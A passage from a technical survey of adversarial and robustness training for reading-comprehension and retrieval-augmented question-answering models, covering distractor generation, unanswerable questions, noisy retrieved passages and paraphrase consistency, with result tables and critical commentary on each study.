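For each of these training sets, someone had to decide in advance what a distractor looks like. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2020) tried to avoid this in *A Robust Adversarial Training Approach to Machine Reading Comprehension* by using the model itself to find text that misleads it.

They begin with a trained model and hold its weights fixed. For each selected training example, they insert ten artificial word vectors between two sentences of the passage. Each vector is a weighted average of the embeddings of up to 200 real words, most of them related to the question or passage. They then adjust the averaging weights by gradient descent to minimise

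$$L_{\text{attack}} = -\frac{1}{2}\left[\log p^{\text{start}}(d_s)+\log p^{\text{end}}(d_e)\right]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\left[\log p^{\text{start}}(s)+\log p^{\text{end}}(e)\right]+R$$

where d_s and d_e are the start and end of a false answer inside the inserted text, s and e are the start and end of the true answer, and λ is 0.5. Minimising the expression in the first brackets, with its minus sign, raises the probability of the false answer. Minimising the second part lowers the probability of the true one. R is a regulariser on the similarity between the inserted vectors and the question and answer sentence. Its sign varies at random, so that some distractors come to resemble the question and others come to differ from it.

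Liu and colleagues turn the finished vectors into text by taking the word with the largest weight at each position, then insert the ten words into the passage. They retrain the model on the original data plus these new examples, then use the retrained model to generate the next batch. They run at most five rounds, each using 5% of the training data. Unlike AddSentDiverse, this procedure approximates the inner maximisation of the min-max formula.

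The text the method finds is not grammatical. For a question about the phlogiston theory of combustion, the text "something on not absent theory absent nor idea lighter quality" misled ERNIE 2.0, a language model from Baidu, into answering "lighter quality".

Liu and colleagues tested the method on AddSent, AddAny and three sets of their own. The first is a version of AddAny with a wider vocabulary. The second repeats the sentence containing the answer, but with the answer deleted. The third adds a negated statement with a fake answer, for example by turning "I like this book" into "I do not like this movie". The table gives F1 for the smaller version of BERT and for ERNIE 2.0.

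| Model and training | Clean | AddSent | AddAny | Wider AddAny | Answer deleted | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 88.4 | 49.9 | 47.8 | 52.8 | 74.4 | 69.9 |
| BERT, AddSentDiverse | 88.3 | 80.4 | 84.9 | 61.2 | 76.9 | 73.5 |
| BERT, generated text | 87.9 | 57.2 | 83.5 | 70.7 | 76.9 | 76.9 |
| BERT, both | 87.8 | 81.7 | 85.2 | 70.0 | 79.2 | 79.2 |
| ERNIE, ordinary | 92.5 | 64.8 | 68.2 | 68.7 | 86.8 | 89.1 |
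| ERNIE, AddSentDiverse | 92.2 | 89.1 | 90.0 | 74.7 | 88.3 | 88.1 |
| ERNIE, generated text | 92.5 | 70.8 | 92.0 | 79.6 | 88.2 | 89.1 |
| ERNIE, both | 91.9 | 89.6 | 91.2 | 79.4 | 88.5 | 88.2 |

Training on the generated text helped most against attacks that resemble it. It raised BERT's score by 35.7 points on AddAny, which also uses ungrammatical strings of words, but by only 7.3 points on AddSent. Training on AddSentDiverse raised the AddSent score by 30.5 points.

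Liu and colleagues argue that their method is more general than AddSentDiverse because it raised F1 by more on their own three test sets, by an average of 4.7 points over four models against 1.7. Most of that average comes from the wider AddAny set, where the gain was 11.2 points. On the two sets with readable sentences, the gains were 0.9 and 2.0 points, and ERNIE did not improve on negated statements. There is little sign that the method protects against a broader range of sentences than AddSentDiverse does, although it does protect against a broader range of word strings.

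Training on AddSentDiverse protected BERT against AddAny as well as training on the generated text did, even though AddSentDiverse's distractors are sentences. This may be due more to the test than to the training, because Liu and colleagues seem to have used ready-made AddAny strings instead of running the search again on each retrained model, and AddAny strings transfer poorly between models. A new search might still find strings that mislead the retrained models. Each round of training did make the model harder for their own generator to mislead, but the gains levelled off after four or five rounds.

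Combining the two kinds of training data gave BERT the best result on four of the five altered sets. The combination helped ERNIE less, raising its average over the altered sets from 86.0 with AddSentDiverse alone to 87.4.

### Training on unanswerable questions

SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions exploit the same weakness as distractors, so training on them might give some protection without altered passages. Tran, Do and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension* by training BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT (a version of BERT designed to predict spans) on either SQuAD 1.1 or SQuAD 2.0.

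They then used a program to add a distractor to passages whose questions had an answer. The program was similar to AddOneSent, but no crowdworkers corrected its output. In a sample of 100 distractors, the researchers found 31 meaningless. The table gives F1 on these questions before and after they added the distractor.

| Model | SQuAD 1.1 | SQuAD 2.0, free to abstain | SQuAD 2.0, made to answer |
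|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 88.4 → 63.8 | 78.4 → 55.2 | 88.5 → 69.6 |
| RoBERTa | 91.5 → 70.5 | 84.8 → 58.0 | 91.4 → 75.1 |
| SpanBERT | 91.5 → 68.6 | 85.8 → 58.9 | 91.3 → 75.8 |

Models trained on SQuAD 2.0 were less likely to give the distractor's answer and more likely to abstain than those trained on SQuAD 1.1, although the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 at first seem to have made them worse. After the attack, RoBERTa trained on SQuAD 2.0 switched from a correct answer to a wrong one on 8.0% of questions and to abstaining on another 20.5%. The version trained on SQuAD 1.1 switched from a correct answer to a wrong one on 24.5%. When Tran and colleagues removed the option to abstain, the models trained on SQuAD 2.0 scored 4.6 to 7.2 points higher than those trained on SQuAD 1.1 on the attacked passages, and about the same on the original ones.

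The advantage carried over to most other datasets. Averaged over the three models and five further datasets, when the models could not abstain, SQuAD 2.0 training raised F1 on attacked passages from 39.3 to 42.3 and lowered it on unaltered ones from 54.5 to 53.7. HotpotQA was the exception, where the training lowered both scores. Because the models had seen no added distractors in training, this is better evidence of transfer than a second variant of AddSent would give, but the gain is far smaller than the roughly 30 points that training with AddSentDiverse adds on AddSent. The gain also depends on knowing in advance that every question has an answer.

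A different distractor can exploit what the models have learned if they are allowed to abstain. Tran and colleagues restated the question with "not" before its first adjective and added a fake answer. For example, one question asks which choice is typically left independent. The correct answer is "encoding", and the distractor says that the "base64 choice is typically left not independent". With these distractors, F1 for the models trained on SQuAD 2.0 fell by 57 to 61 points, and the models switched from a correct answer to an abstention on 38% to 45% of the questions.

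Tran and colleagues suggest that the models find the sentence that shares the most words with the question and predict from that sentence alone whether an answer exists. The negated sentence contains nearly all of the question's words but does not answer it, so the models abstain even though the passage still contains the true answer.

In *Towards Robust Extractive Question Answering Models* (2024), a different training method for SQuAD 2.0 reduced the F1 loss under adversarial attack from 40.7 to 13.2 points. The experiments also suggest that models learn only a narrow skill from SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions. Over three passes through the training data, models got better at recognising these questions but significantly worse at recognising unanswerable questions from another set, which imitates questions from people looking for information.

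## Does training on misleading retrieved passages help generative models?

Many generative systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search component, or retriever, fetches several passages from a large collection such as Wikipedia and a language model writes an answer from them. Retrievers make mistakes, so some passages act as distractors even when nobody has planned an attack.

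Fine-tuning on retrieved passages still helps fairly recent models, but the choice of passages makes only a modest difference. In *Revisiting Robust RAG* (Ding, Tao and colleagues, 2025), fine-tuning raised the exact match scores of two small open models from 2024 by 7 to 14 points. Scores with the best and worst choices of training passages differed by 2 to 3 points.

### What the model should do with a bad passage

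A model should ignore both irrelevant passages and related but unhelpful ones, which share the question's topic without answering it. *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about Abraham Lincoln's date of birth and a passage with the birth date of his son Robert. To ignore this passage, the model first has to notice that the date belongs to someone else. With either kind of passage, the model should take the answer from another passage if it can. Otherwise it should answer from memory or abstain, depending on its instructions.

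A counterfactual passage is on topic but gives a false answer. If another passage gives the true answer, the model should prefer that one. If every passage is false, the correct behaviour is less clear. Reading comprehension in the strict sense would require the model to repeat the false answer, but most RAG tests count the true one as correct. *RbFT* (2025) describes training data made by having a language model invent a wrong answer and rewrite all the original passages to support it. A model trained on this data can succeed only by contradicting all the passages, which might also teach it to reject passages that correct its outdated knowledge.

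Better search does not necessarily solve the problem. Amiraz and colleagues told a model to abstain if a passage didn't contain the answer, and measured how distracting an irrelevant passage was by the probability that the model answered anyway. The highest-ranked irrelevant passages in the search results were the most distracting. When a second model re-ranked the results, the irrelevant passages in the top five were even more distracting, probably because a passage that is wrongly ranked highly by the search component also tends to mislead the language model.

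### How training on mixed passages works

Each training example consists of a question, one or more passages and the correct answer, which is the target whether the passages are good or bad. The loss is the usual one for generative models. A model can reduce this loss by always copying from the passages if they are all good, or by always ignoring them if they are all bad. Training on a mixture should teach it to check whether a passage answers the question.

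The best-known mixture of training passages comes from *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues, 2023). It pairs each question with the top search result, a low-ranked result or a passage from another question's search, with equal probability. *OpenDecoder* (2026) describes a version with several passages per question, which replaces the lower half of the search results with partly relevant and irrelevant passages. This version can also shuffle the passages, which removes position cues, as AddSentDiverse's random placement does.

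### Results on newer models

Ding and colleagues fine-tuned four models on different kinds of passages, then tested them all with the top five search results for each question. The table gives exact match averaged over four question-answering datasets. Passages in the second row contain the answer whenever the search found such a passage.

| Training passages | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen1.5 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
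|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.21 | 34.78 | 29.98 | 32.96 |
| Containing the answer | 39.34 | 46.01 | 38.68 | 40.75 |
| Top search result | 41.66 | 49.15 | 39.33 | 41.16 |
| Yoran's mixture | 40.74 | 47.82 | 40.04 | 41.30 |
| Random search result | 41.07 | 48.30 | 39.40 | 40.72 |
| From another question | 39.82 | 45.87 | 38.27 | 39.72 |
| Several kinds, with IRM | 46.72 | 46.86 | 37.73 | 40.56 |

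Much of the gain from fine-tuning probably has little to do with robustness. Exact match counts a correct answer inside a longer sentence as wrong, and fine-tuning teaches models to answer briefly. Even training only on passages from other questions, which gives a model no practice in finding answers, raised Llama 3's score by 11 points.

IRM (invariant risk minimisation) adds a penalty for differences in the model's loss between kinds of passages. It gave the best result on Llama 2 but not on the other three models. Ding and colleagues conclude that complex robustness training matters less as models improve. Their scores support this for special losses like IRM, but not clearly for the choice of passages, because the gap between the best and worst of the five choices was larger on Llama 3 (3.3 points) than on Llama 2 (2.3). IRM's success on Llama 2 is slightly suspicious, because its scores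 there are close to those for Llama 3 on all four datasets and identical on one, at 53.96.

The differences remain small in large models. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, training on Yoran's mixture instead of on passages containing the answer raised Llama 3 70B's score from 44.80 to 45.84 and Qwen2.5 72B's from 38.86 to 39.99.

Ding and colleagues test on ordinary search results, which mix good and bad passages. A higher score could therefore mean that a model resists bad passages better or that it uses good ones better.

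Liu, Lin and Liu (2026), in *Tackling the Inherent Difficulty of Noise Filtering in RAG*, controlled the noise more closely by giving each model the passages known to support the answer along with three high-ranking passages that did not. They counted a response as correct if it contained the reference answer. Ordinary fine-tuning on such inputs raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 52.4% to 65.7% on Natural Questions and from 61.4% to 86.1% on HotpotQA. GPT-4o, without fine-tuning, scored 61.2% and 82.4%.

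They argue that this kind of training still interferes with the use of good passages. A language model assigns each word piece an attention weight, which determines how much it draws on that piece, by applying a softmax to a set of scores. Suppose fine-tuning changes the scores of two useful pieces, j and k, by u_j and u_k. The ratio of their weights then becomes

$$\frac{a'_j}{a'_k} = \frac{a_j}{a_k}\,e^{\,u_j-u_k}$$

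To filter out noise without changing how the model weighs useful words against each other, fine-tuning would have to lower the scores of useless words and change the scores of all useful words by nearly the same amount. If the changes to two useful words' scores differ by 1, the ratio of their weights shifts by a factor of about 2.7.

Liu, Lin and Liu therefore pass the changes through a curve that is steep around zero and then flattens. This separates useful words from useless ones but treats most of the useful ones alike. Using the curve added 1.9 points on Natural Questions and 1.0 on HotpotQA. These gains fit the theory, but the main tests never give the model only the supporting passages, so the results don't show that ordinary fine-tuning harms the use of good passages.

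Putting the question before the passages instead of after them also helps, without any training. This raised GPT-4o's score on Natural Questions from 56.3% to 61.2%. Language models process text from left to right, so when the question comes first, the model can use it while processing each passage.

### Good and bad passages tested separately

Yoran and colleagues tested good and bad passages separately, on an older model, Llama 2 13B. They fine-tuned it on either 1,000 examples from Natural Questions (NQ) or 500 questions from 2WikiMQA. Questions in 2WikiMQA require several steps, so the model writes and answers intermediate questions, with a new search for each. The table gives exact match for NQ and F1 for 2WikiMQA, measured on 500 questions per dataset and averaged over three training runs.

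| Training and dataset | Top result | Low-ranked result | From another question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without passages, NQ | 42.8 | 37.0 | 31.1 |
| Top results only, NQ | 46.3 | 38.2 | 31.4 |
| Mixture, NQ | 45.7 | 37.9 | 33.8 |
| Without passages, 2WikiMQA | 64.6 | 40.8 | 40.4 |
| Top results only, 2WikiMQA | 66.7 | 43.9 | 37.5 |
| Mixture, 2WikiMQA | 66.9 | 45.0 | 41.6 |

A model given irrelevant passages should be compared with one trained and tested without retrieved passages, which scored 34.1 on Natural Questions and 42.2 on 2WikiMQA. The model trained on the mixture came within 0.6 points of those scores on both datasets.

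Training on misleading passages did not teach the model to ignore useful ones. Given the top search result, it scored about 12 points higher than the no-passage model on Natural Questions and 25 points higher on 2WikiMQA. On Natural Questions, it scored 0.6 points lower than the model trained only on top results, a difference no larger than the variation between training runs.

Other methods can make a model ignore useful passages. Yoran and colleagues also tried a filter that uses a passage only if a separate model classifies it as supporting the answer. The filter protected well against irrelevant passages, but on 2WikiMQA it lowered an untrained model's score with the top search results from 56.0 to 39.9.

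Training on bad passages accounts for only part of the improvement from fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning, Llama 2 13B scored between 17.2 and 28.2 on Natural Questions when given passages from other questions, depending on the examples in its prompt. Fine-tuning without passages raised the score to 31.1, and fine-tuning on the mixture added another 2.7 points.

Training on misleading passages may also lower accuracy on new datasets. Yoran and colleagues trained on two datasets and tested on Bamboogle, a set of about 120 multi-step questions. The model trained on the mixture scored 64.7 with top search results and 43.6 with passages from other questions. The untrained model, prompted with examples that contained no passages, scored 68.0 and 39.5. Fine-tuning seems to have improved accuracy with unrelated passages but reduced it with top search results, although the test set is small and the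 untrained model had more examples in its prompt.

### Training on the most harmful passage

Yoran's mixture selects passages without checking which ones mislead the model. Fang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training*, added this check in a method called RAAT. They prepare four versions of each question's input. One has only a golden passage, meaning a passage that contains the correct answer, and the others add an irrelevant, a related or a counterfactual passage to it. RAAT computes the loss on all four and updates the model using

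$$L_{\text{RAAT}} = 2\left[L_{\max}+0.1\,(L_{\max}-L_{\min})^2\right]+L_{\text{cls}}$$

where L_max and L_min are the highest and lowest of the four losses. The squared term discourages the model from doing much better on one version than on another. L_cls is the loss on an extra task, identifying which kind of noise the input contains. In the min-max formula, S(x) here has only four members, so the method can find the worst one exactly.

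Fang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 4,500 questions and tested it on 3,000. The table shows F1 with the golden passage alone and with each kind of bad passage added.

| Training | Golden alone | + irrelevant | + related | + counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 65.56 | 56.14 | 53.10 | 51.81 |
| Golden passages only | 80.31 | 79.33 | 73.26 | 73.08 |
| Yoran's mixture | 80.10 | 79.25 | 74.81 | 75.46 |
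| All four versions | 85.47 | 85.27 | 83.07 | 83.25 |
| RAAT | 87.15 | 86.80 | 85.14 | 86.29 |

The score with golden passages alone, the nearest equivalent of clean accuracy here, rose along with the others. Most of the improvement came from training on all four versions of every question. Choosing the worst version and adding the two extra terms contributed about 2 points on average. Some of the gain from using all four versions may come from more training, since the model sees four examples per question instead of one.

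The counterfactual result needs particular caution because Fang and colleagues made the false passages for both training and testing in the same way, by replacing the answer in a golden passage with another name or phrase. The model could have learned to spot a name that doesn't fit its surroundings, which would not help against a false passage that someone wrote from scratch.

Every test input also includes a golden passage, but ordinary search may not return one. *DACL-RAG* (2025) attributes an earlier method's weaker results under ordinary retrieval to training data that always contained a golden passage. When Ding and colleagues tested RAAT with ordinary search results, its advantage disappeared. It averaged 40.64 exact match on Llama 2, about the same as simple fine-tuning, and 44.31 on Llama 3, below the scores for all five choices of training passages.

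### Noise outside the training mixture

As with distractor sentences, training protects best against the kind of noise it includes. *Adapting Large Language Models for Multi-Domain Retrieval-Augmented-Generation* (2025) reports an experiment that replaced the least relevant passages in the training data with random ones. The resulting models coped better with random passages, but were not necessarily more robust to longer lists of search results, results that had not been re-ranked, or new subject areas.

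More distracting passages may make better training data. Amiraz and colleagues combined passages from several search methods with passages that a language model wrote to be misleading, such as hypothetical statements and denials of a wrong answer. Training on the most distracting ones improved accuracy by up to 7.5% compared with training on conventional RAG datasets.

Recent reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, still have trouble with hard distractors. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) had a language model write distractors for each question. On MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, the distractors cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 87.3 to 37.4 and the score of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b from 85.0 to 64.3.

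Lee and colleagues also found that fine-tuning can lower a model's scores. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on general instruction data with added distractors. Its average score on their three question-answering sets with retrieved passages fell from 26.5 to 18.4 with hard distractors and from 58.2 to 34.2 with random documents. The larger drop with random documents suggests general damage to the model's abilities more than a specific failure to handle distractors. Lee and colleagues attribute the loss to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites earlier skills.

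Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own responses instead of training it to imitate a reference, did less harm. Rewarding only correct final answers brought the score with hard distractors to 27.4. Adding a reward for picking out the helpful information while reasoning raised it to 29.7. With random documents, the model trained on both rewards scored 57.7, slightly below its starting score.

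## Does training on reworded questions make answers more stable?

A simple way to reduce oversensitivity is to train a model on several wordings of each question, all with the same answer. Gan and Ng trained BERT this way and recovered between 31% and 41% of the F1 lost to rewording, while F1 on unaltered questions fell by about half a point or less. In recent experiments, large language models also gave more consistent answers, but most of these experiments gave the model no passage to read, and consistent answers can still be wrong.

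### Adding 25,000 rewritten questions

Gan and Ng used a network that rewrites a question around a suggested word or phrase, the same one that had helped them build Para-Q. To train for mild rewording, they again took the suggestions from a paraphrase database. They ran the network on SQuAD's training questions and kept the rewrites that a separate model scored above 0.9 for similarity to the original, compared with 0.95 for Para-Q. The lower threshold let in more varied questions but also more that had changed their meaning, and nobody checked them by hand. Gan and Ng added a random 25,000 of these rewrites to the training data, with the original answers.

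To train for Adv-Q, Gan and Ng needed questions that pull a model towards a wrong answer, so they took the suggestions from the passage. A program identifies the type of the correct answer, such as a date or a person, and looks for sentences that contain a different name or number of the same type. It takes noun and verb phrases of at least two words from those sentences and passes them to the network. In the *Doctor Who* passage, where the correct answer is 2009, the program could find the sentence about 1963 and suggest "have been televised". The rewritten question then shares words with the wrong sentence, and a model that picks the sentence with the most shared words gets a high loss. Phrases from the passage can differ a lot from the words of the question, so Gan and Ng lowered the similarity threshold further, to 0.83.

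The table shows F1 before and after retraining. The gap is the F1 that the ordinary model lost when questions were reworded. For example, BERT lost 3.15 points on Para-Q and regained 0.99 after retraining, or 31% of the gap.

| Model | Test set | F1 on reworded questions | Share of gap recovered | Clean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Para-Q | 87.63 → 88.62 | 31% | 91.00 → 90.88 |
| DrQA | Para-Q | 74.25 → 75.00 | 38% | 78.38 → 77.86 |
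| BiDAF | Para-Q | 73.51 → 75.94 | 73% | 77.46 → 77.10 |
| BERT | Adv-Q | 63.18 → 73.85 | 41% | 91.00 → 90.49 |
| DrQA | Adv-Q | 48.94 → 49.86 | 3% | 78.38 → 77.45 |
| BiDAF | Adv-Q | 38.30 → 47.49 | 21% | 77.46 → 76.19 |

Every model improved on the reworded questions and got slightly worse on SQuAD's ordinary development set. A general improvement would have raised both scores, so the gains probably come from better handling of rewording.

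The gains are small in absolute terms, though. BERT's exact matches on Para-Q rose from 848 to 859 out of 1,062, and Gan and Ng give only one score per model, so a difference of this size could be due to chance variation in training. This is less likely because all three models improved. On Adv-Q, BERT went from 32 exact matches to 39 out of 56, BiDAF from 17 to 22, and DrQA from 22 to 23. Gan and Ng do not explain why DrQA gained so little.

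The Para-Q result has the same weakness as Jia and Liang's retraining on AddSent. The same network, using the same paraphrase database, produced both the training and test questions, so the models may partly have learned patterns specific to that network's wording. Adv-Q is a better test in this respect because people wrote its questions, but it has only 56. Gan and Ng did not report how the models trained for one test set did on the other, or how either group did on AddSent.

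Some of the added questions probably have the wrong answer attached. Raters had judged 78.1% of the rewrites equivalent at a threshold of 0.95, and the share is likely to be lower at 0.9 and lower still at 0.83. Phrases from the passage are especially risky. If the network turned the question about HDTV into "Since what year has Doctor Who been televised?", the correct answer would become 1963, but the answer in the training data would still be 2009. Many such examples could make a model overstable, which may be why all three models lost more clean F1 with the passage phrases than with the paraphrase database.

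### Consistent answers and correct answers

Gan and Ng measured how often models answered reworded questions correctly. Many later studies also measure consistency, which is how often a model gives the same answer to different wordings of a question, whether or not the answer is right. For example, a model asked for the capital of Australia in three ways is perfectly consistent if it answers "Sydney" each time, even though every answer is wrong. Answering "Canberra" twice and "Sydney" once would make it less consistent but right two times out of three.

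In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) asked models to complete pairs of sentences such as "Homeland premiered on ..." and "Homeland originally aired on ...". A baseline that always gives the most common answer for each type of fact was 100% consistent and 23.1% accurate, while the larger version of BERT was 61.1% consistent and 48.1% accurate.

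Elazar and colleagues also used a stricter measure, counting a fact as known only if the model completed every wording correctly. BERT scored 29.5%. The larger version of RoBERTa scored 22.5%, slightly below the baseline's 23.1%, although it was right far more often than the baseline on any single wording.

When a question has only one right answer, a model that answers every wording correctly is also consistent. But models with the same imperfect accuracy can differ widely in consistency. If a model gets 80% of questions right in each of three wordings, the share it gets right in all three could be anywhere from 40%, if it never misses the same question in more than one wording, to 80%, if it misses the same questions in every wording.

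*How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (2023) proposes comparing a model's consistency with that of other equally accurate models. It counts a model as consistent on a group of related questions if it answers all of them correctly. One model was consistent on only 8.0% of groups, but an equally accurate model would score lower in 95.2% of cases. A model's answers can also agree without any stable understanding behind them. *From Form(s) to Meaning* (2024) compared a model's answers across languages and found that they were always more consistent on questions it got right than on those it got wrong. This suggests that the model had sometimes reached the right answer separately in each language.

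### Three wordings of a multiple-choice question

In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) fine-tuned three small language models to check their answers against a paraphrase. The questions come from four multiple-choice datasets, three on general knowledge or common sense and one on mathematics. Choi removed every question that came with a passage, so the experiment tests stored knowledge and calculation rather than reading comprehension.

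Each question has three wordings: the original, a paraphrase by Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a paraphrase by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both paraphrasing models received the options and the correct answer to help them keep the meaning. Choi then had Llama 3.1 8B answer every wording eight times, with the options in a different order each time. Choi kept a question if Llama got all eight orders right for only one or two of the wordings. That left 3,134 general-knowledge questions, including 470 for testing, and 7,140 mathematics questions, including 1,071 for testing.

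Here too, average scores hid much of the instability. Before the selection, Llama's accuracy on the general-knowledge questions was 78.5% with the original wording, 77.0% with Gemini's and 79.2% with Claude's, yet 24% of those questions counted as inconsistent. Some of these were only slightly unstable, because a wording fails the test if Llama answers wrongly in even one of the eight orders.

Choi measures consistency with a score called XParaCon. For each question, it takes the model's accuracy on each of the three wordings and computes the standard deviation of the three values. It then averages these over all *n* questions and takes the negative logarithm:

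$$\text{XParaCon} = -\log_2\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{SD}(a_{i1},a_{i2},a_{i3})\right)$$

where *a* with subscripts *i* and 1, 2 or 3 is the accuracy on each wording of question *i*. A higher score means less variation, and a rise of 1 means that the average standard deviation has halved.

XParaCon compares only accuracies, so a question that the model gets wrong in every wording adds nothing to the average, even if the model chooses a different wrong option each time. A model that was always wrong would get an infinitely good score. Real models show a milder version of this problem. Before fine-tuning, Mistral 7B answered only 34.4% of the mathematics questions correctly and Llama 73.8%, but Mistral had the better XParaCon, 2.73 against 1.92.

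During fine-tuning, the models learn to write a paraphrase of the question, check that the same option is still correct, and answer with brief reasoning. The table shows accuracy over all three wordings and the average standard deviation in percentage points, calculated from XParaCon. A lower standard deviation means steadier accuracy.

| Model | General knowledge: accuracy | General knowledge: deviation | Mathematics: accuracy | Mathematics: deviation |
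|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.1 → 79.8 | 22.0 → 16.2 | 73.8 → 68.5 | 26.4 → 20.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 69.7 → 73.5 | 15.8 → 13.8 | 34.4 → 40.5 | 15.1 → 16.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 80.2 → 82.1 | 13.9 → 13.2 | 94.2 → 95.1 | 4.5 → 3.5 |

On general knowledge, all three models became more accurate and more stable. In mathematics, only Qwen improved in both accuracy and stability. Llama became more stable but lost 5.3 points of accuracy. Choi calls this loss minor and says it may point to a trade-off between consistency and correctness. Mistral gained 6.1 points of accuracy but became less stable.

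Llama's large gains in consistency are hard to interpret because the test contains only questions that Llama had answered inconsistently. Almost any change to the model would make it more consistent on some of them, just as patients chosen on a bad day tend to be better a week later. On general knowledge, deviation fell by 5.8 points for Llama but by only 2.0 and 0.7 points for the other two models, whose answers were not used to choose the questions.

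The prompts also differ. Choi told the fine-tuned models to paraphrase the question before answering, but gave the original models a prompt that did not mention paraphrasing. Some of the improvement may come from this instruction rather than the training. Testing the original models with the new prompt would have shown whether it did.

Choi concludes that fine-tuning can make a small model as consistent as a much larger one, but on general knowledge each fine-tuned model still had a lower XParaCon than the larger models in its family. In mathematics, Qwen3 4B scored higher than the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 both before and after fine-tuning. The accuracy figures for the fine-tuned models combine all three wordings, so they do not show how accuracy on the original questions changed.

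### Paraphrases chosen to cause errors

Gan and Ng's network and Choi's paraphrasing models produce rewordings without optimizing for difficulty. The training experiment in *Hallucination-R1* uses a paraphrase generator that searches for wordings that cause errors, so it is closer to the min-max definition of adversarial training.

The generator is Qwen2.5-3B, trained by reinforcement learning in two stages. The first stage rewards paraphrases that another model, DeepSeek-V3, judges equivalent to the original question, with a further reward for making them different from one another. The second gives a reward only if a paraphrase also makes a separate copy of Qwen2.5-3B answer incorrectly. If DeepSeek-V3 judges that the meaning has changed, the reward is zero.

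Even GPT-5, a much stronger model from 2025, gave wrong answers to reworded versions of SimpleQuestions items it had answered correctly. It got a single paraphrase wrong 9.9% of the time, and it got at least one of five paraphrases wrong for 26.0% of the questions.

For the training experiment, the researchers generated paraphrases of SimpleQuestions training questions, discarded those that failed the check on meaning, and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to give the original answers. The test questions came from SimpleQuestions and PopQA, another set of short factual questions. Four models, including the one that generated the training paraphrases, rewrote each test question up to eight times. As in RoParQ, the model answers without a passage.

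*Hallucination-R1* reports the share of questions that Qwen3-8B answered correctly in every wording and the share it answered correctly in at least one. The difference between them is the share with mixed results, and the remaining questions are those it got wrong in every wording. The table shows all three groups, as percentages, for two of the paraphrasing models.

| Test questions | Paraphrases by | Always right | Mixed | Always wrong |
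|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQuestions | *Hallucination-R1* | 6.08 → 16.93 | 32.25 → 18.51 | 61.67 → 64.56 |
| SimpleQuestions | DeepSeek-V3 | 5.72 → 18.33 | 36.31 → 17.63 | 57.97 → 64.04 |
| PopQA | *Hallucination-R1* | 3.79 → 8.06 | 20.53 → 14.97 | 75.68 → 76.97 |
| PopQA | DeepSeek-V3 | 6.09 → 10.62 | 20.38 → 13.87 | 73.53 → 75.51 |

Fine-tuning made the model's answers much more consistent. With DeepSeek-V3's paraphrases of SimpleQuestions, the share of questions the model got right in some wordings and wrong in others fell from 36.3% to 17.6%. Two-thirds of that drop was matched by a rise in questions it always got right, and the other third by a rise in questions it always got wrong. A consistency score alone would count both changes as improvements. The share it always got wrong rose with all four paraphrasing models on both datasets, by 1.3 to 6.1 points.

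Accuracy, averaged over individual paraphrases, rose by 2.9 to 5.2 points on SimpleQuestions and by 1.4 to 2.7 points on PopQA. It also rose on paraphrases from models that were not used to produce the training data, so Qwen3-8B had not merely adapted to one generator's style.

It is less clear that difficult paraphrases caused the improvement. The experiment has no comparison model fine-tuned on the original questions or on ordinary paraphrases, and practice in giving short factual answers could explain part of the gain. The researchers call the experiment preliminary. They also do not report the fine-tuned model's score on the original questions, so the effect on ordinary accuracy is unknown.

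### Reworded questions with passages

*Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) describes the recent experiment closest to reading comprehension. Its method, Con-RAG, fine-tunes a model to answer each question from the top five search results. The paper also reports accuracy on the original questions.

For each training question, the model samples four answers to each of six wordings. Con-RAG then rewards an answer *o* both for resembling the answers to the other wordings and for matching the reference answer *y*:

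$$r(o) = \frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{o' \in O}\text{sim}(o,o') + F_1(o,y)$$

Here *O* is a sample of answers to the other wordings, and sim measures how many words two answers share. The first term rewards consistency and the second rewards correctness.

The researchers compared Con-RAG with ordinary fine-tuning on the paraphrased questions and their reference answers, a method close to Gan and Ng's. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. Correctness is measured on the original questions, and an answer counts as correct if it contains the reference answer. For agreement, the model received the same passages with every wording of a question. Agreement is the share of pairs of answers to different wordings that a larger model judged consistent. TriviaQA is a collection of trivia questions.

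| Dataset | Correct: no fine-tuning | Correct: ordinary fine-tuning | Correct: Con-RAG | Agreement: no fine-tuning | Agreement: ordinary fine-tuning | Agreement: Con-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 74.0 | 29.0 | 83.0 | 88.5 | 81.2 | 93.0 |
| HotpotQA | 42.0 | 47.2 | 48.0 | 71.9 | 78.5 | 88.2 |
| MuSiQue | 12.0 | 23.0 | 25.0 | 69.7 | 79.8 | 92.7 |
| 2WikiMQA | 37.0 | 33.0 | 40.0 | 76.4 | 83.3 | 95.5 |

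Con-RAG raised both agreement and clean accuracy on all four datasets. Ordinary fine-tuning on paraphrases improved agreement on three, but its accuracy rose on two and fell on two, dropping from 74% to 29% on TriviaQA. The researchers blame training on one exact form of each answer. That seems unlikely to explain such a large drop, because the accuracy measure accepts the reference answer anywhere in the response. A poorly tuned training run is at least as plausible. Most of the accuracies are whole percentages, which suggests that each test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

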